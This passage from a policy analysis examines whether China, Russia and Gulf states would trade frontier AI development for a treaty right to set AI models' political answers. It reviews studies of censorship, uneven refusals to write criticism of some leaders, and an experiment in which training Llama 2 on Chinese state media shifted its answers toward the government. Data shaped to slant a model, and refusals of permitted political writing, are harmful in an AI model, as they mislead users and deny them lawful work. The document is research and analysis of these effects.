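These comparisons make the other explanations less likely to account for the whole gap, but Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused it. They observed finished models and could not compare otherwise identical companies with and without the rules. ChatGLM comes closest to such a comparison, because the version they tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. It refused much less than the other Chinese models. But it is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain the difference.

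Pan and Xu also queried the models through programming interfaces, so they may have missed filters that companies add to their apps. The rates they report do not show whether a model would pass China's current safety tests, which use different questions.

### Newer Chinese models

Later tests suggest that the pattern has continued. In November 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot, and measured how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. The average was about 26 percent in Chinese, roughly the same as for DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 percent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic.

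A model's answers also depend on where people use it. *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Colville, Yang and colleagues funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, compared the downloadable Kimi K2 Thinking with the version on Moonshot's international website, which can search the internet. The downloadable model repeated official positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The website version gave balanced answers on some subjects, citing sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others, it began an answer based on international sources, then stopped and showed a refusal message, which suggests a filter.

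Newer models are not necessarily more open. Colville and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square in several languages, while the later Qwen3 refused some questions that Qwen2.5 had answered. Their report is qualitative, and they tried each question only about three times, so it gives examples of what the models do rather than reliable rates.

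The newest Chinese model in these tests is DeepSeek V4 Pro. The political scientist Solomon Messing had an AI model compare pairs of answers from nine current models and pick the answer more favorable to China in each pair. DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked as the most favorable in both Chinese and English. Some of its English answers used Party phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy."

### Russian and Gulf models

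There is much less evidence about Russian models. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia, including Sber's GigaChat. The study asked them to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages and analyzed more than 156,000 answers.

Noels and colleagues looked for refusals, which they call "hard censorship," and missing facts, which they call "soft censorship." They counted a fact as missing if a model's answer left it out but most of the other models' answers mentioned it. For example, a biography of Stalin that left out accusations of genocide could count. This method cannot detect an omission that most models share. The models refused only 3.3 percent of the requests overall. Most models either refused or left facts out, and few did both. The researchers found that censorship was mostly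 tailored to the developer's home audience.

That finding is unsurprising given Russia's speech laws and the developers' dependence on the state. But the study asked about people, not about the war in Ukraine or "traditional values," and it predates Russia's AI law by more than a year. Nobody can yet measure how Russia's planned values test will change answers. Neither Pan and Xu nor CAISI tested any Russian models.

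There is somewhat more evidence on how Chinese models describe Russia. According to CEPA, an American think tank, Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that DeepSeek concealed key information about Estonia's security and added Chinese propaganda. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that when the Estonians asked about the Russian atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, DeepSeek gave a vague answer and added, unprompted, that China supports peace. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* cites another study in which DeepSeek rated Vladimir Putin more favorably than Western models did.

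Russian companies that build on Chinese models may therefore start with some answers that suit the Kremlin. But these tests covered DeepSeek, and Yandex built its Alice AI from Qwen.

Colville and colleagues describe a test of K2-Think, a model that a university in the UAE built on Qwen2.5. (It is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.) They asked it about abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen. The model's English answer gave the facts. Its Arabic answer stated that the same information was unreliable, that the UAE government denied wrongdoing, and that any allegations needed "objective" investigation.

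The Emirati government would want its citizens to read this kind of answer, but the test does not show that anyone in the UAE asked for it. The evasive wording resembled the Chinese government's, so it may have come from Qwen, but it could also reflect the Arabic training text or a choice by the university. One model tested on one subject is far too little evidence to describe the region. Noels and colleagues did not test any Gulf models, so their study includes no comparison with Falcon, ALLaM or Fanar.

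### Western models and criticism of rulers

Some Western models behave a little as if their developers had a legal duty to protect Xi Jinping from a user in Australia, though the developers have no such duty. The evidence comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta pays for it through a trust but had no role in the study.

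In March 2026 the Board tested ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five "restrictive" places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five "permissive" ones that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it asked the models about a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

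Two of the seven requests were for critical material: a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The Board sent each request five times, in English, from an Australian internet address. It reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services with the services' optional safety filters turned off, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

On average, the models refused 34 percent of the requests for critical material about restrictive places and 14 percent of those about permissive ones. The rates varied widely by model, as those for eight of the ten show. The model the Board calls "Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5.

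| Model | Developer | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16 percent | 59 percent |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7 percent | 35 percent |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4 percent | 30 percent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1 percent | 30 percent |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0 percent | 30 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23 percent | 24 percent |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0 percent | 0 percent |
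| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0 percent | 0 percent |

The pattern also appears in requests about individual leaders. The next table shows how many times out of five each model refused to make a flyer criticizing each leader.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
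| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some refusals cited a rule against criticizing any political leader, although the same model had just produced a flyer against Trump. Others cited danger to the user or local law, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the king, which Gemini 3 Pro mentioned. The Board warns against taking these reasons at face value because a model's explanation of its answer is not reliable evidence of what produced it.

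Restrictive laws cannot fully explain the refusals. Taiwan protects free speech well, but the models refused more requests about it than about any other place with permissive speech laws, and the difference was largest for Anthropic's models. Developers may have trained their models to be careful with subjects that cause international disputes, whatever the local law.

Reluctance to criticize a government is also different from approval of it. When the Board asked for yes-or-no opinions, the models refused 41 percent of the time for both groups of places. The other answers were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments, but also less likely to find good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57 percent mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent of the 145 for permissive places. Many of the answers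 about restrictive places therefore seem to concern the protester's safety more than the government's merits.

Unlike the other models, DeepSeek's usually gave favorable opinions of China's leaders and institutions. DeepSeek-V3 did so in all 60 of its answers about them, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84 percent of its 56. R1 was favorable in only 2 percent of its answers about Turkey, so it did not simply favor whoever was in power.

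The study did not include Russia, the UAE or Qatar, and its few requests cannot represent everything people ask. It also could not show what caused the differences. The Board thinks some may come from weak associations in the training data, and that the more consistent ones probably come from post-training.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models without contacting a developer, by filling the internet with its own text. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this in six studies, published in Nature as *State media control influences large language models* (2026).

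Researchers collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles based on government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long passages from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 percent of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, about 3 to 24 percent matched, depending on the leader or institution. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this text.

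OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for signs of state media in it by testing the companies' models. They gave the models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web.

In the next study, Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They used Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model originally trained on little Chinese text, and trained separate copies on scripted news, other state-controlled news or ordinary Chinese web text. All three kinds of text made the model's answers in Chinese more favorable to the government, and scripted news had the strongest effect. A copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favorable answer than the original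 almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original answered yes, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

This is the study's most direct evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training data themselves. But a small model that knows little Chinese may be unusually easy to influence. Nobody outside AI companies knows how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

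Waight and colleagues therefore looked for the same effect in commercial models. A model's answer draws more heavily on training text in the language of the question, so state media should have more influence on answers in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China asked in Chinese and in English, with the answers unlabeled and translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was about 50 percent, the rate expected by chance. When an AI model was the judge, the figure for questions about China was 84 percent for GPT-4o's answers and 88 percent for Claude Opus's.

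Finally, they studied 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of the speakers of their main language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favorable models' answers about its government tended to be in its own language compared with English. The 37 include neither Russia nor any Gulf state, whose languages have many speakers elsewhere. Messing, a coauthor, repeated the main tests with current models and found the same pattern.

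The language of the prompt can matter more than who built the model. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) asked two American and two Chinese models to write letters, reports and other texts about 60 political issues. Overall, the positions in these texts differed somewhat more between English and Chinese than between American and Chinese models. On issues concerning China, the share of entirely positive texts rose from 6 percent in English to 22 percent in Chinese for GPT-4o-mini, and from 11 to 30 percent for DeepSeek-V3.

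Pan and Xu found instead that a model's origin mattered more than language, but they measured refusals on heavily censored subjects. Lim and Röttger measured opinions on subjects in the news, which the models rarely refused to write about. A plausible reading is that Chinese law mainly determines which questions a model refuses, while the training data has more influence on its tone.

### Law, data and caution

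The evidence points to three causes: legal compulsion, training data shaped by the state, and developers' own caution. These can overlap, since unclear rules make Chinese companies more cautious, but they have different implications for whether a government needs a formal right to set AI behavior.

In Pan and Xu's study, GPT-4o refused none of the questions in Chinese, while DeepSeek refused more than a third. Legal compulsion is the most likely explanation for most of this gap. China cannot compel OpenAI in the same way, so the more of the gap the law explains, the more a treaty right to set AI behavior would be worth to China.

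State media also influences foreign models, without anyone's consent. American models already tend to answer questions about China's leaders more favorably in Chinese than in English. To the extent that a government only wants a friendlier tone, it has less need for a formal right. But state media cannot make a model reliably withhold a fact or repeat an official sentence, and the developer can counteract its influence with more post-training.

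Waight and colleagues expect this method to work best when an institution publishes a lot in consistent wording, in a language that few outsiders use and that is scarce in training data. The UAE shares Arabic with more than twenty other states, including rivals with large media companies. Russia's state media competes with independent outlets that publish in Russian from abroad. Both governments would probably find it harder than China to shape a foreign model's answers through training data alone.

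A government can benefit from developers' caution without giving anything up, and that caution can affect users outside the state's territory, whom a formal right would not cover. The Oversight Board's requests, for example, came from Australia. If caution were the main cause, a government might get many of the refusals it wanted without asking.

A restrictive government could not count on models to refuse requests for criticism of it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of the requests for critical material about restrictive places, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none, and a developer's next model can behave differently. Caution is also more likely to make a model refuse to criticize a government than to make it support one. Llama 4 Maverick refused to make any of the five flyers against Xi, but whenever it gave an opinion on whether to support a restrictive government, it said no. A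 government that wanted dependable refusals or favorable answers would still need the developer's agreement.

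## What these governments ask for in international talks

In diplomatic texts, the five governments ask mostly for technology and a role in setting the rules. They write very little about chatbots' answers, which China's domestic rules cover in detail. China has come closest to asking for control over those answers, in a single sentence from 2023.

### China's proposals

In the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asks countries to "respect other countries' national sovereignty and strictly abide by their laws" when they supply AI products and services. It also opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion, spreading disinformation, intervening in other countries' internal affairs."

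If OpenAI offered ChatGPT in Shanghai, the first of these principles would require it to follow the Interim Measures, including the ban on harming the national image. But OpenAI could comply by staying out of China, as it does now. The initiative is a political declaration without inspectors or penalties. It does not oblige any company to supply a model or call on the American government to punish a company that breaks Chinese law.

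The principle on public opinion is vaguer. China does not define manipulation, so an official could apply the word to a network of fake accounts or to an accurate answer about June 1989. The principle would also restrict Chinese developers. Estonia has complained that DeepSeek added Chinese propaganda to its answers, which is the kind of conduct the principle describes.

The initiative also says that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their social system. It objects to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, a phrase that in practice refers to American limits on chip exports. It supports creating an international AI institution within the UN framework.

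The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), also from the foreign ministry, consists mostly of these other requests. Its 13 points deal mainly with data centers, open-source software, energy, technical standards and training for developing countries. The plan repeats the call to respect national sovereignty but drops both the demand that foreign providers obey local law and the objection to manipulating opinion. China may have expected developing countries to care more about computing power, or thought the 2023 text still covered the subject.

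In July 2026 China raised sovereignty again at UN talks on cybersecurity. The ministry's announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents "digital sovereignty" as a new principle that follows "cyber sovereignty," China's older claim that each state may govern the internet on its territory. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the ministry argues that every country may choose its own AI technologies, products and services. This right is much weaker than a right to change a product. China could use it to defend rejecting ChatGPT in favor of Qwen, but not to make OpenAI retrain ChatGPT.

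The paper also includes the line "State governance should not be replaced by private sector governance." This is probably a general objection to how the internet is run, since it appears beside complaints about small groups of states and unilateral rules. But a government could also quote it against OpenAI's Model Spec, in which a company decides what its chatbot will and won't say about politics.

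Xi Jinping came closer to discussing model behavior at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), he argued that AI should not erode the uniqueness of different countries' cultures, and that people must shape its values with "humanity's common values." In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the specialist Johanna Costigan suggests Taiwan as a test of this position. Taiwan is building a language model on its own government data, traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, and she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

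### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest diplomatic project on AI is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had ratified the agreement, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a foreign ministry briefing. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

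Magliveras, a professor of international law, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article (2026). WAICO is to match AI suppliers with countries that want AI, train people, support open-source development, and align members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It covers only civilian AI, and none of its listed functions gives a member control over a foreign model's answers.

Members decide by consensus or, if they cannot reach one, by two-thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the minimum quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would then be enough to pass a decision. China could formally be outvoted, although it is the host and the main supplier of technology. A decision would not bind OpenAI or Google, because the United States has not joined.

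WAICO could still affect content indirectly. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, writing in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), expects it to make state control of information look normal to the officials it trains. In the same collection, Veronika Blablová sees it mainly as a way to distribute AI to countries that lack it, and thinks norms may spread more through Chinese models than through documents. If she is right, a ministry that adopts Qwen because it is cheap may also get some of Qwen's refusals without asking for them.

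Signing does not mean a country endorses China's rules on speech. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, expects China to use WAICO to prepare common positions for the UN. But Basu also observed in May that developing countries had not fully accepted China's vision and that many valued human rights safeguards.

### Russia's older demand

Russia signed the WAICO agreement through Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to Putin, and so gained a vote in an AI body that Western states do not run. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a post-Soviet group, welcomed WAICO as a step toward rules that take account of countries still building their digital capacity. The leaders of the BRICS countries, including Russia, China and the UAE, had similarly called in their July 2025 statement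 on AI for the UN to be at the center of AI governance, for wider access to the technology, and for respect for each country's right to regulate it.

Russia has pressed hardest on non-interference. In September 2024 it tried to amend the Pact for the Future, a UN declaration whose annex covers digital technology and AI, by adding that the UN must not intervene in essentially domestic matters. The General Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment.

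Russia's most direct request for other states' help in curbing content predates chatbots. In 2011, Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct for information security. States that accepted it would have cooperated in curbing information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability, or their "spiritual and cultural environment." If the United States had accepted the code and it were applied to chatbots, the United States would have had to help Russia curb answers that offend "traditional values." The code was voluntary and never won general support. In a 2015 revision, its sponsors narrowed the pledge to material that incites terrorism, separatism, extremism or hatred.

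### What the Gulf states ask Washington for

The Gulf states have directed their main requests to the United States, asking for chips. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced an AI partnership and a planned five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. That November, Saudi Arabia signed its own AI partnership with the United States, and the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of two companies, the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. The announced conditions covered security and reporting, to keep the chips from ending up in China, and did not address what a chatbot may say about a ruling family.

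Qatar and the UAE joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in January 2026. The United States later relaxed its chip restrictions for the UAE after Emirati support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline published alongside MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The UAE thus obtained more hardware through an alliance, without an AI treaty.

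The region has not aligned entirely with Washington. Oman is a founding member of WAICO (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*), and the UAE belongs to BRICS. Saudi Arabia has also promoted the 2024 Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic world, which sets out ethical principles based on Islamic values but does not claim a right to retune American models.

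| | What it asks for first | What else it wants | What it asks for on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Open supply chains and equal rights to develop AI | A larger role for the UN and WAICO | Foreign providers should obey local law |
| Russia | Non-interference and a vote on the rules | Access to technology | Help in curbing destabilizing information, in the 2011 code |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar | American chips and investment | A voice for developing countries at the UN | No demand in the partnerships' announced terms |

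The order is a judgment based on public texts and deals, and a government may not state a demand it expects others to refuse. For example, the UAE's reported hopes for its own ChatGPT became public through a news leak.

### The UN and G20 talks of 2026

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. According to the UN record, the United States and Paraguay voted against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, so none of the five governments opposed the panel or abstained. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for international frameworks that fairly include developing countries. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar belong to that group, so at the UN they share its request for a voice in rule-making, though this request hardly appears in their deals with Washington.

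The G20, which includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, has moved away from creating new institutions. Before technology ministers met in North Carolina in September, an American official said Washington would urge members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026). The ministers then agreed on principles meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). The G20's leaders meet in Miami in December.

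UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants nearly the opposite. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, he asked states to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) also reports that the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, wanted every country to be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. China could endorse Mottley's wording without changing its domestic rules.

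The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI-driven falsehoods had fueled polarization and weakened trust in institutions, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Of the subjects he raised, falsehoods are the easiest to turn into a demand about content. Russia punishes "false information" about its army and China bans "false and harmful information," so either could propose a clause against AI falsehoods and apply its own definition at home. To prevent this, negotiators would have to settle who decides what is false.

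### What treaties already allow and forbid

States already have a treaty basis for blocking a foreign chatbot. Article 34 of the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, reserves member states' right to cut off, in accordance with their national law, private telecommunications that appear dangerous to state security or contrary to their laws, public order or decency. The ITU defines telecommunication broadly enough to cover a chatbot's answer sent from a data center in Texas to a phone in Riyadh.

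Article 34 covers only transmission, so a government cannot use it to demand that a chatbot answer differently. Chatbot traffic is normally encrypted, so a network operator usually cannot pick out one banned paragraph, and the government has to block the whole service or leave it alone.

By contrast, Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information "regardless of frontiers" and through any medium. The covenant gives this right to people who use a chatbot, though not to the chatbot itself. A state may restrict this freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

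| State | Bound by ITU Article 34? | Bound by ICCPR Article 19? |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | No; signed in 1998 but never ratified |
| Russia | Yes | Yes; the Soviet Union ratified in 1973 |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | No; never signed |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No; never signed |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes; joined in 2018 |

"National security" and "public order" appear in Chinese and Russian speech law too, but the covenant sets a stricter test for restrictions. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, said in General Comment No. 34 (2011) that restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, and that a state may not ban material from a website merely because it criticizes the government or the political system. By that standard, Russia could restrict a chatbot that reveals troop positions but not one that calls the invasion of Ukraine a mistake. The committee cannot enforce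 its view, and Russia punishes such criticism.

A new treaty would not release Russia or Qatar from Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The covenant has no withdrawal clause, and the UN Human Rights Committee holds that parties cannot leave. The United States is also a party. An American law that made OpenAI withhold lawful political opinions for a foreign government would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which a treaty cannot override.

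### Recognition or new control

Suppose OpenAI opened ChatGPT to users in Russia, and someone in Moscow asked who killed the civilians in Bucha. Under Article 34, Russia could block ChatGPT. A treaty right to set AI behavior, which existing texts do not grant, would let Russia require OpenAI to keep the service running and give an answer that complies with Russian law. If OpenAI refused, Russia could complain to the American government, which would have its own duty under the treaty.

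The wording of China's proposals suggests that it mainly wants recognition of a power it already uses. It asks others to "respect" its sovereignty and its choice of products, and American companies can do both by staying out of China. China's conduct suggests the same. If it were eager to set ChatGPT's answers, it could invite OpenAI to apply for a filing, but it blocks the service and promotes its own models. Recognition would still be useful to China because other governments would have weaker grounds to condemn the blocking or treat it as a trade barrier.

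There is some evidence that these governments want more. The 2023 initiative places a duty on whoever supplies the AI, and the 2011 code would have enlisted foreign governments against unwelcome information. China might also get some of this control without a treaty if other countries copied its rules, because a company that refuses to make a special version for one country may reconsider if twenty require something similar. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) warn in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that the spread of Beijing's standards would raise American AI companies' costs and create more political dilemmas for them.

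On balance, a wish for recognition explains the Chinese and Russian positions better than a wish for new control does. The clearest request for foreign governments' help is fifteen years old, and its sponsors later narrowed it. The UAE seems the most likely to want new control over a foreign developer, but it made that request to OpenAI as a customer and investor.

China's position also conflicts with the proposed bargain. In its 2023 initiative, China treats obeying local law as a duty every supplier already has, and developing AI as every country's equal right. A negotiator who offered China the right to set AI behavior in return for closing its frontier programs would be asking it to give up its claim to develop AI in order to secure obedience it considers already owed.

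## How much a treaty right would be worth

The case for offering an authoritarian government a right to set AI behavior, in return for giving up frontier development, depends on four premises:

1. These governments already pay for control over AI answers, so they must value it.
2. A treaty right would give them control they lack.
3. They would trust the right to last.
4. They would give up frontier development to get it.

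All four have to be true of the same government. China's strict output rules, for example, are good evidence that it values control, but that doesn't help a negotiator if China would gain nothing from the treaty right.

### What control already costs

The sacrifices a government makes for control are better evidence of how much it values control than its leaders' speeches are. China gives up access to the best foreign models for this control.

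Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared open-weight models with the best closed models available to the public. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot in Beijing. It scored 337 on an index of capability, and the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier, so by this measure people using Kimi were about three months behind people using Claude.

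This is only a rough guide to what China gives up through its policy, because Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. A closed Chinese model might be closer to the frontier, and American companies may have stronger unreleased models. Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months.

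China might also exclude American models for reasons other than politics, such as protecting its own companies or keeping data in the country. The American developers refuse to serve China anyway. So it would be wrong to count the whole gap as what China gives up to control political answers.

But protectionism cannot explain the rules China imposes on its own companies. Keyword libraries, banks of test questions and staff who label examples all cost Moonshot money, and they do nothing to protect it from OpenAI. Qian estimates that approval of a new model usually takes two to five months, about as long as China's lag behind the United States in AI. China puts these burdens on companies it wants to succeed, which is strong evidence that it values acceptable answers for their own sake.

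A ban on foreign models would hurt Russia much more than it hurts China. Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI development at Sberbank, said in an interview that Russian models are about six months behind Chinese ones and perhaps twelve months behind the best American ones (Vesti, *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России*, 2026). He blamed a shortage of advanced chips. Frolov has a product to promote, so the real gap may be wider. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that Russian models built on Qwen place well outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards.

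Russia has chosen not to accept that tradeoff, and many of its businesses use foreign models. Yandex, one of Russia's leading AI developers, rents out models on its AI Studio platform. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Qwen accounts for 21.2 percent of the text processed there, DeepSeek for 13.5 percent and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models for 7.5 percent, or about 42 percent in total. Customers of MTS's cloud service used 11 times as much text from Chinese models in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

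Some Russian companies also want models they cannot download. By the end of the summer about 50 sole traders were selling businesses access to foreign models through Chinese proxies, with a turnover of 100 to 150 million rubles ($1.2 to $1.8 million), according to Lenta.ru's *В России возник бизнес по серой продаже китайских прокси для доступа к ИИ* (2026). The figures come from a company that sells such access.

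Russia values control, but not enough to cut its companies off from software they rely on. China can be stricter because its own models are nearly as good as the ones it excludes.

The Gulf monarchies have given up the least. People in Dubai and Riyadh can use the global version of ChatGPT. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all spent money on their own models, but they may have wanted better Arabic, prestige or independence. The best evidence that a Gulf government would pay for political control is still one unnamed person's account of what the UAE hoped to get from OpenAI.

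### What the right would add

China already controls its own companies' models at every stage, and Russia can retrain Qwen as it likes, so a treaty right over those models would be redundant, a problem that affects benefit sharing in general. But neither government can retrain a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2. With a treaty right, China or Russia could let that model in and have its answers changed. They would mainly gain a better model. The right would give them less political control than they have over models at home, but perhaps enough to make the better model acceptable.

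A treaty right would give China less control over a foreign model than it has over domestic ones, because a foreign company's staff would do the work. If protests broke out in a Chinese city one evening, an official could phone Moonshot and have a new filter running within hours. At OpenAI, lawyers would first ask whether the treaty covered the request, and the American government might also want a say. Chinese officials can inspect a model's training at home, but they would have to judge a foreign model by its answers.

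The UAE has more to gain, because a treaty could oblige OpenAI to make changes that it can now refuse.

A supporter of the bargain could reply that the alternatives may not last. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, Russia would have only an aging copy of Qwen while closed models kept improving, and the right would become more valuable every year. A treaty could have the same effect by forbidding new open-weight releases. But the right would keep gaining value only if somebody were allowed to keep building better models. If a treaty stopped everyone from doing so, as MIRI proposes, China could keep using Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the American models it lacked would never get much further ahead.

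### Whether a government would trust it

A state that closed its frontier program could lose access to its best models in an afternoon and need years to replace them. The supplier's government would risk mainly its reputation by cutting it off. According to Finke, that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other. Nobody knows whether they will. If AI made the United States so rich that it didn't need much from other countries, it would lose little by breaking a promise to Russia.

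A supplier could also exploit the dependence without breaking any promise. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefit sharing to pressure weaker ones into policies against their interests. In a dispute over Ukraine or oil production, for instance, Washington might win a concession just by hinting that the service might have to stop.

Negotiators could reduce the danger by letting the state close its program in stages and keep its chips and researchers until the supplier had honored the right for several years. They could also store a copy of the foreign model in the country under joint guard and release it to the government if the supplier broke the deal. But both safeguards weaken the treaty. A state that could restart its program in a few months would barely have closed it. The supplier would be reluctant to send a copy of its model, because a government that got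 hold of it could use it for cyberattacks as well as for censored chatbots.

The UAE has less reason to worry about a cutoff than the others. It already relies on the United States for advanced chips, and an Abu Dhabi investment company owns shares in OpenAI. China and Russia have the most reason to expect a cutoff because they are American rivals.

### Whether a government would close its frontier program

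Dennis and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that companies building the most advanced general-purpose models were mainly in the United States and China, while companies in France, Canada and the UAE were trying to catch up. China is therefore the only one of the five governments with a frontier program to close. That program gives China exports, military applications and independence from American suppliers, which a version of ChatGPT that gave acceptable answers about Taiwan would not replace.

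Russia would give up little more than a hope if it promised never to build a frontier model. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, its developers train on a mix of Chinese chips and Western chips that they bought before the export controls or that smugglers brought in through other countries. The promise would still trouble the Russian government, which worries about an "off button" in foreign hands. Saudi Arabia and Qatar would give up even less.

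The bargain therefore appeals most to the states whose restraint would do the least to prevent a dangerous superintelligence. A promise by Qatar not to build one, for example, would help very little.

A state that is far behind today may not stay behind. Finke's example of why a party might need to leave a treaty quickly is a country outside it that had been well behind and then acquires enough chips to match the leaders. The UAE could become that country, since it has money, energy and a planned five-gigawatt data center campus. A promise not to train frontier models there would be valuable. But most of the campus's chips will presumably be American, so the United States could make that promise a condition of selling them and would not need to offer the UAE any say over chatbots' answers.

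### A formula and an example

A government deciding whether to accept the bargain would compare it with what it could have otherwise:

Value of the right = worth of the treaty package − worth of the best alternative

The treaty package would give a government foreign frontier models and the right to set their behavior. The government's best alternative could be its own models, including open-weight ones it has retrained, or a contract with a foreign developer.

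The scores below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Each option gets up to 10 points for capability and up to 10 for the government's control over answers.

| Government | Treaty package | Best alternative | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 10 + 7 = 17 | Its own models: 9 + 10 = 19 | −2 |
| A Gulf state | 10 + 7 = 17 | A contract: 10 + 5 = 15 | +2 |
| Russia | 10 + 7 = 17 | Its own models: 4 + 9 = 13 | +4 |

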